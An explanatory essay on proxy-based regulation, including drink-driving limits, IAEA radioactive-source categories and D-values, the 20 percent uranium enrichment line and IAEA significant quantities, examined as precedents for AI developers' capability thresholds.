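# Control thresholds and hazard lists as precedents for AI capability thresholds

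## What a stand-in for risk is and why regulators use one

A control threshold is the value of a measurable attribute, such as the speed of a computer or the enrichment of uranium, at which legal duties begin. A hazard list names items that a government regulates because they are on the list. Governments use thresholds and lists to control dangers they cannot measure directly, including those posed by radioactive sources, explosives, dangerous microbes and detailed satellite photographs. Since 2023 several developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have written their own thresholds, which depend on what an AI model can do. The older regimes are useful precedents because officials and manufacturers have worked with many of them for decades.

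Safety engineers define risk as a combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) takes this definition from ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide for people who write safety standards. Suppose one chemical tank has a 1 in 100 chance each year of a leak that kills one person, and another has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a leak that kills a thousand. Both have an expected toll of 0.01 deaths a year, but many regulators would treat them differently because they set separate limits for the death of an individual and for accidents that kill a group. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes these separate limits in its review of how other industries limit risk.

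A proxy is a measurable attribute that a rule uses in place of the risk. In drink-driving law, the risk is a driver too impaired to drive safely, but American states have made it an offence to drive with a blood alcohol level above a fixed figure, 0.08 or 0.10. Blood alcohol level is the control parameter, the attribute the rule measures, and the fixed figure is the threshold. Some drivers above the threshold are not intoxicated. Schauer and Zeckhauser (2007), in *Regulation by generalization*, argue that most regulation probably works this way, with a ban on driving through red lights standing in for a ban on driving unsafely, and a minimum voting age standing in for a judgement of each voter's maturity.

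### Why rules seldom use risk itself

A few regimes do limit risk directly. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Koessler and colleagues, who collected these figures, define such limits as limits on *estimated* risk. An analyst can't measure the probability directly and has to estimate it from accident records, models and expert opinion, and for rare disasters the records are thin. Pollution control has the same difficulty on a smaller scale. An inspector can easily measure the chemicals that leave a factory, but the risk to people living nearby is much harder to estimate.

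People also disagree about how much risk to accept. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable frequency of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million per year to 1 in 100 billion per year, depending on the industry and the country. Differences between the activities presumably explain some of that gap, but some of it must come from judgements that measurement can't settle, about what a life is worth and how cautious to be when the estimates are poor. A company that needs a low risk estimate to go ahead also has a reason to produce one, and the uncertainty makes that easier.

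Regulators also use a stand-in because a firm has to know before it acts whether a rule covers it. Anyone who enters or leaves the United States with more than $10,000 in cash, for example, must report it to customs. The government's concern is drug money and money laundering, but a traveller can tell whether the rule applies by counting the cash. Even Todd Zywicki, a critic of the asset-size cutoffs in American banking law, acknowledges in *Regulatory Tripwires* (2026) that bright-line rules promise "simplicity, administrability, and certainty".

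Regulators could instead write rules about the harm and leave the rest to the firm. The chapter "Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design" in the National Academies' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018) separates rules that address the ultimate problem from rules that address one step on the way to it. American workplace law has a rule of the first kind, a general duty on employers to keep the workplace free from recognised hazards. This duty needs no proxy, but it gives employers no specific instructions in advance, and the penalty often comes only after someone has been hurt. Elsewhere, the report adds that some managers will gamble that the loss will never happen, and that a catastrophe may cost more than the firm responsible can pay. Both are reasons to add rules that apply before an accident.

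The main objection to proxies is that they penalise people who have done nothing wrong. New York once made it a crime to sell a magazine without its cover, because retailers could claim refunds for unsold copies by returning only the covers, and dishonest ones then sold the rest. In 1961 the state's highest court struck the law down because it presumed fraud instead of requiring proof in each case. Schauer and Zeckhauser defend laws of this type, partly with arithmetic. Suppose that a court convicts only when it is 99 percent certain that the defendant sold a coverless magazine, and that 99 percent of such sales are fraudulent. The chance that a convicted seller committed no fraud is then 1 − (0.99 × 0.99), or almost 2 percent, compared with about 1 percent for an ordinary offence such as burglary. They concede the extra error, but reply that the seller knew the rule and could have followed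 it, and that courts which judge case by case often rely on the same proxy anyway. For example, Florida treats anyone who possesses more than 28 grams of cocaine as a trafficker. Illinois requires proof of an intent to sell, but lets the jury infer that intent from a large quantity, without publishing a threshold.

The point about Illinois seems right. Advance notice of the rule is a weaker answer, at least for industrial goods. A traveller with $11,000 can fill in a form, but a manufacturer whose harmless product crosses a control threshold may need a licence for every sale, however well it knows the rule.

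### Thresholds, lists and tests

Proxy rules take three forms. A numerical threshold imposes duties based on a value, as the $10,000 cash rule does. A named list imposes them based on identity. Narcotics law, for example, lists designated drugs, and a prosecutor has to show only that the substance is on the list, without evidence that the particular packet would have hurt anyone. The third form is a test that sorts items into classes, each with its own duties. An electrical component may have to pass a test for shock resistance, which has two classes, pass and fail. Other tests have more.

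A rule can combine these forms, as Florida's cocaine law does with a list (the drug must be cocaine) and a threshold (28 grams). The forms also tend to fail in different ways. A threshold covers even products that nobody foresaw, provided they have the attribute it measures. A list does not cover a new item until someone adds it. A test also covers new items, but someone has to obtain a specimen and pay for the test, and the result holds only to the extent that test conditions resemble real ones.

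### An invented example

A hypothetical regulator wants to keep pumps away from people who would use them to make a weapon. Of the 200 models on sale, 20 are dangerous because a weapon maker could use them, and the other 180 are harmless. Customs officers cannot tell them apart by looking, so the regulator requires an export licence for every pump with a maximum pressure of 50 bar or more. The rule covers 18 of the dangerous models and 30 of the harmless ones.

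A false positive is a harmless item that the rule catches, and here there are 30. A false negative is a dangerous item that the rule misses, and there are 20 − 18 = 2. The rule catches nine in ten of the dangerous pump models. But only 18 of the 48 models that need a licence are dangerous, or 37.5 percent, so most of the licensing work goes into harmless pumps.

The regulator can move the threshold. A threshold of 40 bar catches all 20 dangerous models but also 80 harmless ones, while a threshold of 60 bar catches 14 dangerous models and only 10 harmless ones. The last column of the table adds up the errors, assuming that missing one dangerous model is as bad as catching ten harmless ones.

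| Threshold | Dangerous models caught | False positives | False negatives | Dangerous share of models caught | Weighted errors (10 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bar | 20 | 80 | 0 | 20% | 80 |
| 50 bar | 18 | 30 | 2 | 37.5% | 50 |
| 60 bar | 14 | 10 | 6 | 58% | 70 |
| 50 bar, after pumps improve | 18 | 120 | 2 | 13% | 140 |
| 60 bar, after pumps improve | 14 | 75 | 6 | 16% | 135 |
| 70 bar, after pumps improve | 8 | 30 | 12 | 21% | 150 |

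The 10 to 1 weighting is a choice. If one false negative counts as much as *c* false positives, the total error is 80 at 40 bar, 30 + 2*c* at 50 bar and 10 + 6*c* at 60 bar. The 60-bar line is best when *c* is below 5, the 50-bar line when *c* is between 5 and 25, and the 40-bar line when *c* is above 25. Two officials who agree on every fact about pumps can therefore disagree about the threshold because they disagree about *c*. Schauer and Zeckhauser likewise describe the best regulatory choice as one that weighs the frequency and consequences of each kind of error.

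As technology improves over the next few years, ordinary pumps for farms and car washes come to run at higher pressures, and 120 of the 180 harmless models now reach 50 bar. The weapon and the 20 dangerous models have not changed. At the old threshold, false negatives stay at 2 but false positives rise from 30 to 120, so only 13 percent of the pumps that need a licence are dangerous. Raising the threshold to 70 bar would bring false positives back to 30, but the rule would then miss 12 of the 20 dangerous models. If a false negative counts ten times as much as a false positive, the best of the three thresholds is now 60 bar, with a weighted total of 135, compared with 50 at the old optimum. Pressure used to separate weapon pumps from ordinary pumps fairly well, but it has become a poor proxy, and changing the threshold cannot fix that.

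### Four questions for any regime

The example suggests four questions to put to each regime.

1. Why this attribute? A useful attribute lies on the causal path to the harm. The National Academies committee gives mercury as a good case: power plants emit much of the mercury in the environment, doctors attribute neurological illness to it, and instruments can measure it in the flue gas. A limit on equipment noise, on the other hand, would do little to prevent factory fires. The committee also warns of the "streetlight effect", named after the drunk who looks for his keys under the lamp because that is where he can see. Officials can end up regulating whatever is easy to measure.

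2. Why this value? Blood alcohol limits of 0.08 and 0.10 use the same attribute, so the attribute alone cannot have fixed the number. Officials have justified their values with a calculation of harm, a physical test, the judgement of experts or a look at what the market already sells. This affects how long the value lasts. Better products do not change what a dose of radiation does to a human body, but they quickly change what counts as an ordinary computer.

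3. Who may change it, and on what evidence? Where an amendment requires long and costly proceedings, the National Academies committee expects rules to fall out of date and to hold back better remedies. Even an American rule that simply refers to an industry standard ordinarily needs an amendment before a later edition of the standard counts. The evidence is also likely to be lopsided. False positives turn up as licence applications and complaints from manufacturers, who can document lost sales. A false negative usually stays invisible until someone misuses the item.

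4. How do the regulated parties respond? The committee cites a study of risk-management rules for hazardous chemicals in which some small firms moved chemicals off-site, so that the amount on the premises fell below the threshold. Some of those chemicals then sat in unsafe conditions, and the risk went up. A response can also be entirely honest and still unwelcome. Manufacturers who designed packages to pass a child-resistance test produced some that adults could hardly open.

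### AI capability thresholds as proxies

An AI capability threshold is a described level of AI ability at which a developer's safety policy requires stronger safeguards. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) records that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a policy with such thresholds. A simplified example is the ability to give a person with little training substantial help in making a biological weapon. The developer tests the model and, if it reaches the described level, adds safeguards such as tighter security or restrictions on use. These thresholds are proxies because they describe what a model can do, not how probable or how large a harm would be. Ziosi and colleagues explicitly use "capabilities as a proxy for risk". Koessler and colleagues list factors outside the model that also affect risk, including how many people want to misuse it, how competent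 they are and how well society has prepared. They still use capabilities because evaluators can test an ability more easily than they can estimate a risk, which is the usual reason for using a proxy.

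## Limits calculated from a model of harm: radioactive sources

Doctors use radioactive sources to treat cancer, factories use them to measure liquid levels in tanks, and pipeline crews use them to photograph the inside of welds. Many are sealed capsules that do little harm inside their shielding. Accidents happen when someone loses, abandons or steals a source and another person picks it up without knowing what it is.

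The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body that publishes nuclear safety standards, calculates a separate limit for each radionuclide, or radioactive form of an element. This limit, called the D-value, is the activity above which the material, if uncontrolled, could cause severe injury or death. Activity is the number of atoms that decay each second, measured here in terabecquerels (TBq), or trillions of decays per second. Each radionuclide needs its own limit because activity alone is a poor proxy for harm. A capsule of cobalt-60 gives off gamma rays that pass through the body, while polonium-210 gives off alpha particles that the outer layer of skin stops, so the same activity can be deadly in one capsule and almost harmless in another. *Dangerous quantities of radioactive material (D-values)* (IAEA, 2006) explains the method.

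### How the IAEA calculates a D-value

The calculation starts from an injury and works back to an amount of material. The injury must kill, threaten life or permanently reduce the person's quality of life. This includes a burn that needs surgery but not reddened skin. The model covers only deterministic effects, which don't occur below a certain dose and become more severe as the dose rises above it. The IAEA leaves out cancer, which becomes more likely as the dose rises but has no clear starting point.

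For a source that stays intact, the IAEA uses two scenarios:

- Someone carries the unshielded source in a pocket for 10 hours. The limit is 25 gray (Gy, a unit of radiation energy absorbed per kilogram of tissue), which is enough to kill a patch of flesh of 50 to 100 square centimetres to a depth of about half a centimetre.
- Someone spends 100 hours in a room, one metre from the unshielded source. The limit is 1 Gy to the torso.

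In both scenarios the dose equals *F* × *T* × *A*, where *F* is the dose rate per unit of activity, *T* the exposure time and *A* the activity. The limiting activity is the dose limit divided by *F* × *T*. In the room scenario, 1 gray over 100 hours is 10 milligray an hour, so a source reaches the limit if it delivers that dose rate at one metre. The lower of the two limiting activities is the value for intact material, called D1.

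The IAEA calculates a separate value, D2, for material dispersed by a fire, an explosion or a broken capsule. D2 covers people who breathe in the material, swallow it, get it on their skin or stand in a cloud of radioactive gas. For inhalation, the IAEA assumes that a tenth of the source becomes breathable and that one person inhales a thousandth of that tenth, as somebody might in half an hour in a closed room of 300 cubic metres. It regards both fractions as cautious. The dose at which it expects severe injury depends on the organ and the type of radiation. For beta and gamma radiation to the lung, that dose is 6 Gy within two days.

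The D-value is the lower of D1 and D2.

| Radionuclide | Typical use | D1, intact (TBq) | D2, dispersed (TBq) | D-value (TBq) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cobalt-60 | Cancer treatment, sterilisation | 0.03 | 30 | 0.03 |
| Iridium-192 | Weld inspection | 0.08 | 20 | 0.08 |
| Caesium-137 | Level gauges, blood irradiators | 0.1 | 20 | 0.1 |
| Strontium-90 | Power supplies for remote equipment | 4 | 1 | 1 |
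| Polonium-210 | Static eliminators | 8,000 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The D-value for cobalt-60 is based entirely on the danger of being near an intact source, because it would take a thousand times as much cobalt-60 to reach the limit through dispersal. For polonium-210, the D-value is based on dispersal instead. Because the rule is to use the lower of the two values, a regulator does not need to predict whether a lost source will stay intact.

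### How reliable the numbers are

The IAEA produced many of its D-values quickly, using available data and professional judgement, because emergency planners needed them. It later recalculated them with a statistical model in which the limit is the dose that would injure 5 percent of the people exposed. In this model the probability of injury is 1 − exp(−*H*), where *H* = ln 2 × (dose ÷ *D*₅₀)^*V*. *D*₅₀ is the dose that would injure half of the people exposed, and *V* sets how steeply the risk rises with dose.

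For fatal damage to the bone marrow, with supportive medical care, *V* is 6 and *D*₅₀ is 4.5 + 0.1/*r* Gy, where *r* is the dose rate in gray per hour. The second term raises *D*₅₀ at low dose rates because the body has time to repair some of the damage. At the room scenario's rate of 0.01 Gy an hour, *D*₅₀ is 14.5 Gy, and the dose that would kill 5 percent is about 9.4 Gy. The scenario's limit is far lower, at 1 Gy, which the IAEA chose because it is the lower bound for severe injury to any of several organs, including the eyes and the reproductive organs.

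The two methods agree closely for most intact sources, but they differ by a factor of three to five for some materials that are dangerous to inhale. For plutonium-238, for example, the early value was 0.06 TBq and the model gave 0.2. For californium-252, the early value was less strict than the model's, at 0.02 TBq compared with 0.009. The IAEA judged the agreement good and kept the early values. That seems reasonable for a scheme whose categories each span at least a factor of ten, but it means that being 20 percent above or below a category boundary has little significance.

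Accidents provide another check on the D-values. The smallest lost source known to have caused severe injuries by accident was a caesium-137 source in Lilo, Georgia, of 0.12 to 0.16 TBq, or 1.2 to 1.6 times the D-value. Deaths have generally involved higher ratios. Two people died in China after a cobalt-60 source of about 12 times the D-value lay in a room for two weeks, and eight people died in another accident from an iridium-192 source of about 15 times the D-value. These accidents fit the D-values well, but they are not an independent test because the IAEA considered the accident record when it designed the room scenario. One exception is a patient who died after medical staff left an iridium source of only 0.13 TBq inside her body for four days, a kind of exposure that none of the scenarios covers.

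The model also excludes injuries to a foetus. Counting them would have made the limits for intact sources about ten times stricter. The IAEA left them out because it expected very few accidents to involve a woman in the most sensitive weeks of pregnancy, and because it thought overly cautious values would waste resources and mislead the public about the risk.

### Five categories and the sum rule

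A regulator divides the activity of a source, *A*, by the D-value of its radionuclide. The IAEA's *Categorization of Radioactive Sources*, a 2005 safety guide for national regulators, uses this ratio to sort sources into five categories.

| Category | Ratio A/D | Examples | Danger from the unshielded source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 or more | Large irradiators, cancer teletherapy machines | Probably fatal to be close for minutes to an hour |
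| 2 | 10 to under 1,000 | Industrial radiography | Possibly fatal to be close for hours to days |
| 3 | 1 to under 10 | Some industrial gauges, oil-well instruments | Fatal only in unlikely cases, after days to weeks |
| 4 | 0.01 to under 1 | Bone densitometers, static eliminators | Permanent injury very unlikely |
| 5 | Under 0.01, but above the exempt amount | X-ray fluorescence analysers | No permanent injury |

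Only some of these cut-offs come from the model of harm. The cut-off at 1 follows from the definition of the D-value. The cut-off at 10 marks the activity at which, in the IAEA's assessment, a life-threatening exposure could happen in a relatively short time. Without a higher cut-off, generators with enormous activities would have shared a category with much weaker medical sources, so the IAEA added one at 1,000 based on operating experience, professional judgement and past accidents. It chose the cut-off at 0.01 in the same way. The IAEA describes the boundaries as largely a matter of international consensus.

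The IAEA also uses judgement when it assigns a whole type of equipment to a category. In 1987, scavengers took a caesium-137 teletherapy source from an abandoned clinic in Goiânia, Brazil, and its radiation killed four people. The source had an activity of 50 TBq and a ratio of 500, which by itself would put it in category 2. The IAEA now places all teletherapy sources in category 1, whatever their ratio. It does the same with the generators that power remote equipment, partly because they are often left unattended.

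Several weak sources in one place can be as dangerous as one strong source, so the IAEA allows regulators to add them up. For each radionuclide, the regulator divides the total activity by the D-value, and then adds the results:

aggregate A/D = Σ (total activity of radionuclide *n* ÷ D-value of radionuclide *n*)

Suppose a factory keeps four caesium-137 gauges and one cobalt-60 gauge in the same storeroom, each with an activity of 0.185 TBq. The caesium gauges have a ratio of 1.85 each, and the cobalt gauge has a ratio of about 6.2. Each gauge alone is in category 3, but their ratios add up to about 13.6, which puts them together in category 2. In the United States, guidance from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian nuclear materials, contains an equivalent "unity rule". The rule applies when the amounts, each divided by a "quantity of concern", add up to more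 than 1. With the category 2 amounts as the quantities of concern, the storeroom's total is about 1.36.

### An ordinary radiography source

Industrial radiographers check welds by placing a strong gamma source on one side of a pipe and film or a detector on the other. A typical iridium-192 source for this work has an activity of 3.7 TBq. The D-value of iridium-192 is 0.08 TBq, so the ratio of activity to D-value is about 46, which puts the source in category 2.

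The ratio falls as the iridium decays. Half of the iridium is gone after 74 days, and after a little over five months the activity drops below 0.8 TBq, ten times the D-value. On the ratio alone, the source would then be in category 3. But the IAEA recommends category 2 for all industrial radiography because the work has caused a relatively large number of accidental exposures. The recommendation moves a typical source of ytterbium-169, another radionuclide used in radiography, up two categories, since its ratio of 0.62 would otherwise put it in category 4.

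A source's category determines the duties that apply to it. The main international document is the Code of Conduct on the Safety and Security of Radioactive Sources, a set of recommendations to governments. Under the Code, a government should enter every category 1 and 2 source in a national register. If the owner wants to send the radiography source abroad, the exporting government should notify the importing government in advance. It should also satisfy itself, as far as practicable, that the recipient has a licence and that the importing country has the staff, equipment and laws to manage the source. The importing government should make similar checks before it consents. The Code provides for exceptional circumstances in which a country cannot meet these conditions.

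An American company that owns a category 1 or category 2 quantity of radioactive material has further duties under Part 37 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the NRC's physical protection rules. The company must vet employees before they can be alone with the source, and it must be able to detect and respond to a theft. Part 37 does not impose these duties on a company with a single category 3 gauge.

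### From emergency planning to security

The scheme began as a response to Goiânia and other accidents with lost or badly managed sources. In September 1998, experts met in Dijon, France, to discuss the safety and security of radioactive materials. A year later, the IAEA's governing board approved an action plan that called for a ranking of sources. The first version, the IAEA's *Categorization of Radiation Sources* (2000), led to a system with three categories that covered only a limited range of uses.

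The attacks of 11 September 2001 made governments more worried that terrorists would deliberately spread radioactive material, for example with a "dirty bomb". The IAEA replaced the three categories with five in 2003, and the 2004 version of the Code of Conduct uses the same system for categories 1 to 3. The NRC supports the IAEA's method, and European Union law also relies on it. For radionuclides missing from its own table, the Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2013/59/Euratom* (2013) adopts the D-values from the IAEA's 2006 publication.

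D-values came from emergency planning, where officials needed to know which lost sources could badly hurt someone. The IAEA considered basing its categories on the activity limits in its transport regulations, but rejected those limits because they were designed for packages in transit. It judged D-values more suitable because they and the categories both concern severe early injury. That focus makes sense for accidents but less clearly for terrorism, because an attacker could do great damage without injuring many people through radiation.

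### The harms the model leaves out

The National Academies, in reports of 2008 and 2021, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, argue that D-values leave out contamination, evacuation and economic loss, which they say dominate the security risk. The GAO has also reported weaknesses in the American controls on sources below category 2.

The IAEA's descriptions of the categories support the critics. If someone disperses a category 2 source, the IAEA expects little or no risk of immediate health effects beyond about a hundred metres, and considers permanent injury very unlikely even close by. But the area that needs cleaning up could approach a square kilometre, about thirty times the area within a hundred metres of the source. In Goiânia, workers had to demolish houses and remove soil, but this cleanup does not count towards the source's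 ratio of 500.

Iridium-192 and caesium-137 show how the omission affects the ranking. Their D-values are almost equal, at 0.08 and 0.1 TBq, but after a year about 3 percent of the iridium would remain, compared with about 98 percent of the caesium, which has a half-life of 30 years. This difference hardly matters to a person who finds a capsule in the street, but it matters a great deal to a city deciding whether to clean a district or abandon it.

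The IAEA left out the social and economic effects of radiological accidents because, when it wrote the 2005 guide, it knew of no method for measuring and comparing them, especially between countries. Clean-up costs vary by country, but a given dose injures people in the same way everywhere, so a scheme based on injury could work for all governments. The calculation also leaves out cancer, though the IAEA pointed out that sources in higher categories generally carry a higher risk of it too.

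These are good reasons for an international scheme but weaker ones for a national regulator such as the NRC, which doesn't need a method that works in every country. The NRC could estimate the cost of cleaning up an American city under American standards and use the result to decide which sources need guarding. It could keep the IAEA's categories for trade and emergency planning.

The lower-value rule could accommodate such an estimate if a regulator calculated a third value, for contamination, and used the lowest of the three. But this value would depend on how clean the government wants the ground to be and how much disruption it will accept, which are political choices. It could also bring many more sources under stricter controls. If a contamination limit reduced the value for caesium-137 from 0.1 to 0.01 TBq, the 0.185 TBq gauge in the storeroom example would have a ratio of 18.5 instead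 of 1.85. It would move from category 3 to category 2, and a factory with one such gauge would need the same kind of security as a radiography company. The dose calculations cannot determine whether that security is worth the cost, because the answer depends on how much weight the regulator gives to a rare but very expensive contamination of a city.

The IAEA's guide does not cover nuclear material, the uranium and plutonium that could fuel a chain reaction. That material has its own accounting unit, the significant quantity.

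## The 20 percent enrichment line and significant quantities of nuclear material

Officials who control uranium and plutonium worry mainly that a government or terrorist group will use them to make a nuclear weapon. The rules use uranium enrichment and the amount of material as proxies for that risk.

Mined uranium is less than 1 percent uranium-235, an isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is the heavier isotope uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Today's power reactors typically run on uranium enriched to below 5 percent, while weapon-grade uranium is usually above 90 percent. The IAEA classes uranium below 20 percent as low-enriched and uranium at 20 percent or above as highly enriched, which is subject to much stricter controls. Uranium becomes gradually more useful for weapons as enrichment rises, with no abrupt change at 20 percent, so someone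 had to choose the number.

### A line drawn for exported reactor fuel

In December 1953 President Eisenhower offered to share nuclear technology with other countries for peaceful purposes, a policy called Atoms for Peace. *On the Origins and Significance of the Limit Demarcating Low-Enriched Uranium* (Brown and Glaser, 2016) traces the 20 percent line to the export plans that followed. American officials expected that a country would begin with a small research reactor and might later buy a power reactor from an American company. In August 1954 a National Security Council directive supported exports of research reactors and their fuel, provided the fuel was "of less than weapons grade". The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, had warned his American counterpart in May that the spread of power reactors would leave more material available for weapons.

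No agency had officially decided what "weapons grade" meant. Lawrence Hafstad, who directed reactor development at the US Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an answer in a memorandum later in 1954. Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory, had advised that uranium enriched to 10 percent was unsuitable for any practical weapon, though Hafstad added that nobody could set a definite upper limit. He recommended two rules:

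- Treat uranium enriched up to 10 percent as safe in any amount.
- Treat uranium enriched to between 10 and 20 percent as insignificant for weapons only if a country's total holdings stay under a cap, which becomes tighter as the enrichment rises.

Hafstad conceded that someone might manage to make a weapon within his limits, writing that it would "require the utmost ingenuity", so he did not treat 20 percent as the point at which uranium became usable. Brown and Glaser infer that he chose 20 percent largely to suit the reactors. With fuel at that level, a research reactor would need only about 20 to 25 percent more uranium-235 than an American reactor running on weapon-grade fuel, so foreign customers would face little extra cost or loss of performance. The cap was meant to limit the risk of supplying this fuel.

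The cap depended on Hafstad's forecast that most countries would want very low-power reactors and that 10 percent fuel would meet much of the demand. This soon proved wrong. American companies sold several larger reactors abroad, and many customers preferred fuel at the full 20 percent. Even one of the larger reactors could strain a country's allowance, especially once used fuel accumulated at the site. Countries with several projects, such as Germany and Japan, would quickly have exceeded theirs. The government abandoned the cap, and officials later forgot it had existed.

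In 1958 the United States also gave up the 20 percent line and began to export weapon-grade fuel. Most of the research reactors it had supplied switched to the new fuel, and exports grew quickly. The line returned twenty years later, when growing concern about the spread of nuclear weapons led the government to set up the Reduced Enrichment for Research and Test Reactors programme. The programme was meant to develop low-enriched fuels so that civilian research reactors could stop using highly enriched uranium. Brown and Glaser found that nobody considered bringing back the cap.

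In 1980 the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation, a study led by the IAEA, recommended reducing the enrichment of research reactor fuel, preferably to 20 percent or less, and described that level as internationally recognised to be "a fully adequate isotopic barrier" to use in weapons. The 1954 memorandum was much more cautious about the same material. Brown and Glaser describe no technical finding from the intervening years that would justify the added confidence. Classified work may have supported it, but the published history shows only that governments kept the permissive half of Hafstad's second rule and dropped the condition attached to it.

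The line has still helped by giving the conversion programme a clear target, and a reactor that moves from weapon-grade fuel to 20 percent fuel is a much smaller risk. But a single target can leave partial progress uncounted. Tabirian, reporting on a 2016 National Academies study, wrote that 74 research reactors worldwide still used highly enriched fuel, and that the expected completion date for conversion had slipped from 2018 to 2035. Some high-performance reactors could not run on any existing low-enriched fuel. Reif (2016), in *Interim Step on HEU Reactors Proposed*, explains that the committee therefore wanted some reactors to move first to a lower enrichment still above 20 percent. This would reduce the danger without changing the fuel's legal class, so a government that counted only completed conversions would get no credit for it.

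### How the IAEA counts material

The IAEA deals with amounts through safeguards, a system of accounts and inspections designed to show whether anyone has diverted nuclear material from peaceful use. Countries without nuclear weapons accept safeguards when they join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA's standard agreement with them calls for timely detection if "significant quantities" of nuclear material are diverted, but doesn't define the term.

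According to Cochran's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (2005), an advisory group of technical experts studied the problem for several years and recommended numerical values to the IAEA in 1977. The group presented them as provisional guidelines for planning inspections and judging the results, rather than as requirements, and the IAEA accepted them on that basis. The 2022 edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary still contains the values for significant quantities.

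| Material | IAEA class | Significant quantity | Goal for detecting a diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | Direct use | 8 kg of plutonium | One month, or three months if irradiated |
| Highly enriched uranium (20 percent or more) | Direct use | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month, or three months if irradiated |
| Low-enriched uranium (below 20 percent) | Indirect use | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

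"Irradiated" material has been inside a reactor and needs more processing before anyone could use it in a weapon. The time goals can be longer in countries where the IAEA has concluded that there is no undeclared nuclear material or activity.

A significant quantity is roughly the amount of nuclear material at which the IAEA can no longer rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive device. It includes an allowance for unavoidable losses in processing. The IAEA uses the value to plan inspections, and a smaller amount is not necessarily safe. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, rejects two descriptions that writers often use: the amount in one bomb, and the smallest amount that a bomb needs.

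The IAEA watches uranium much more closely if it is enriched to 20 percent or more. Suppose a store of fresh fuel contains 75 kg of uranium-235. At 19.75 percent enrichment, the store holds one significant quantity, and the IAEA aims to detect a diversion within a year. At 20 percent, the material is almost the same, but the 75 kg counts as three significant quantities, and the IAEA aims to detect a diversion within a month.

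The IAEA states the 20 percent line more strongly than Hafstad did. It defines indirect-use material as material that nobody can make into a nuclear explosive without enriching it further or transmuting it in a reactor. Brown and Glaser point out that this is not entirely consistent with the 1954 analysis, which called only material enriched up to 10 percent safe in any amount.

### The American position in 1977

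A declassified NRC paper, *US Position on IAEA Safeguards Effectiveness Principles* (Shea and Smith, 1978), describes a cable that the State Department sent to US embassies in October 1977. The cable set out the amounts of missing material that IAEA safeguards ought to detect. The figures were 8 kg for plutonium, 25 kg for highly enriched uranium and 75 kg for low-enriched uranium, the same as the IAEA's. They came mainly from the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, then a separate part of the US government. Shea and Smith told the NRC's commissioners that nobody had done a formal study to produce the criteria or rigorously checked that they were consistent with each other.

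That criticism applies to the American text. The paper shows that the United States backed the numbers before its own officials had tested them. It doesn't prove that the international values lacked a better basis, because the IAEA's advisers had worked on the question for years and the cable came too late for the September meeting that officials had hoped to influence.

The cable also put the line between high and low enrichment at 10 percent. According to the cable, the United States would accept 20 percent but opposed an intermediate category that began at 10. The only explanation given was that the IAEA had practical problems making distinctions at 20 percent. The NRC's staff wanted a fuller rationale and, without one, asked for 20 percent, which American domestic rules already used. They also saw a problem with the amounts. They argued that low-enriched uranium could not be used directly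 in an explosive in any quantity, yet its value was only three times that for highly enriched uranium, so either the first value was too low or the second was too high.

The staff also worried that people would misread the values as permission. If the IAEA announced that it was looking for losses of a certain size, a country might conclude that smaller losses did not matter, even if repeated. The staff thought this risk might outweigh the benefits of publishing any values.

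### From an amount to an inspection schedule

Inspectors compare a plant's records with their own measurements. The two rarely match exactly, because every measurement contains some error, so the IAEA has to decide how large a discrepancy is worth investigating, based on the chance of detecting a real loss and the chance of a false alarm. For plutonium and highly enriched uranium, the 1977 cable proposed a detection probability of 95 to 99 percent and a false-alarm probability of 1 to 5 percent.

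Standard statistics show how much these choices demand. If the errors follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, the smallest loss that inspectors can reliably detect is

*M* = (*z*ₐ + *z*ᵦ) × *σ*

where *σ* is the standard deviation of the measurement error, and *z*ₐ and *z*ᵦ depend on the chosen false-alarm and detection probabilities. At the lenient end of the cable's ranges, with 95 percent detection and 5 percent false alarms, each *z* is 1.645, so *M* is about 3.3*σ*. At the strict end, with 99 and 1 percent, each *z* is 2.326 and *M* is about 4.7*σ*. To detect the loss of one significant quantity, the inspectors therefore need a standard deviation no larger than about 30 percent of that quantity at the lenient end, and about 21 percent at the strict end. The NRC's staff suspected that some combinations within these ranges were practically impossible. They also doubted that inspectors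 could meet the plutonium goal in any country with a large reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from used fuel.

More frequent inspections help because less material passes through the plant between them. If the measurement error grows in proportion to the material processed, inspecting twice as often halves the error in each period, so inspectors can detect a loss half as large. This is the logic behind Moore's estimate that lowering the significant quantity for plutonium from 8 to 4 kg would require inspections about twice as often.

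The estimate is rough because the IAEA also schedules inspections to meet its time goals, which depend on how long a country would need to convert the material into weapon components. Cochran pointed out that those conversion times might also change if the IAEA lowered its significant quantity values substantially. A plant that inspectors already visit every month might need better instruments more than extra visits, but either would raise the cost.

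### Why the values have not moved

Cochran and Christopher Paine, then at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued in the 1990s that the values for direct-use material had no sound technical basis. They proposed cutting the values for plutonium and highly enriched uranium to about one-eighth of the IAEA's figures. The US Department of Energy, which runs the American weapons laboratories, uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the IAEA's value.

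Moore attributes the department's lower figure to different assumptions about the adversary, so the two figures can differ without either body having miscalculated. But those assumptions are a weak defence of the IAEA's higher figure, because the adversary in IAEA safeguards is a national government, which usually has more money and expertise than a group of thieves. The case for a lower plutonium value therefore seems strong, even if one doubts that it should fall by a factor of eight.

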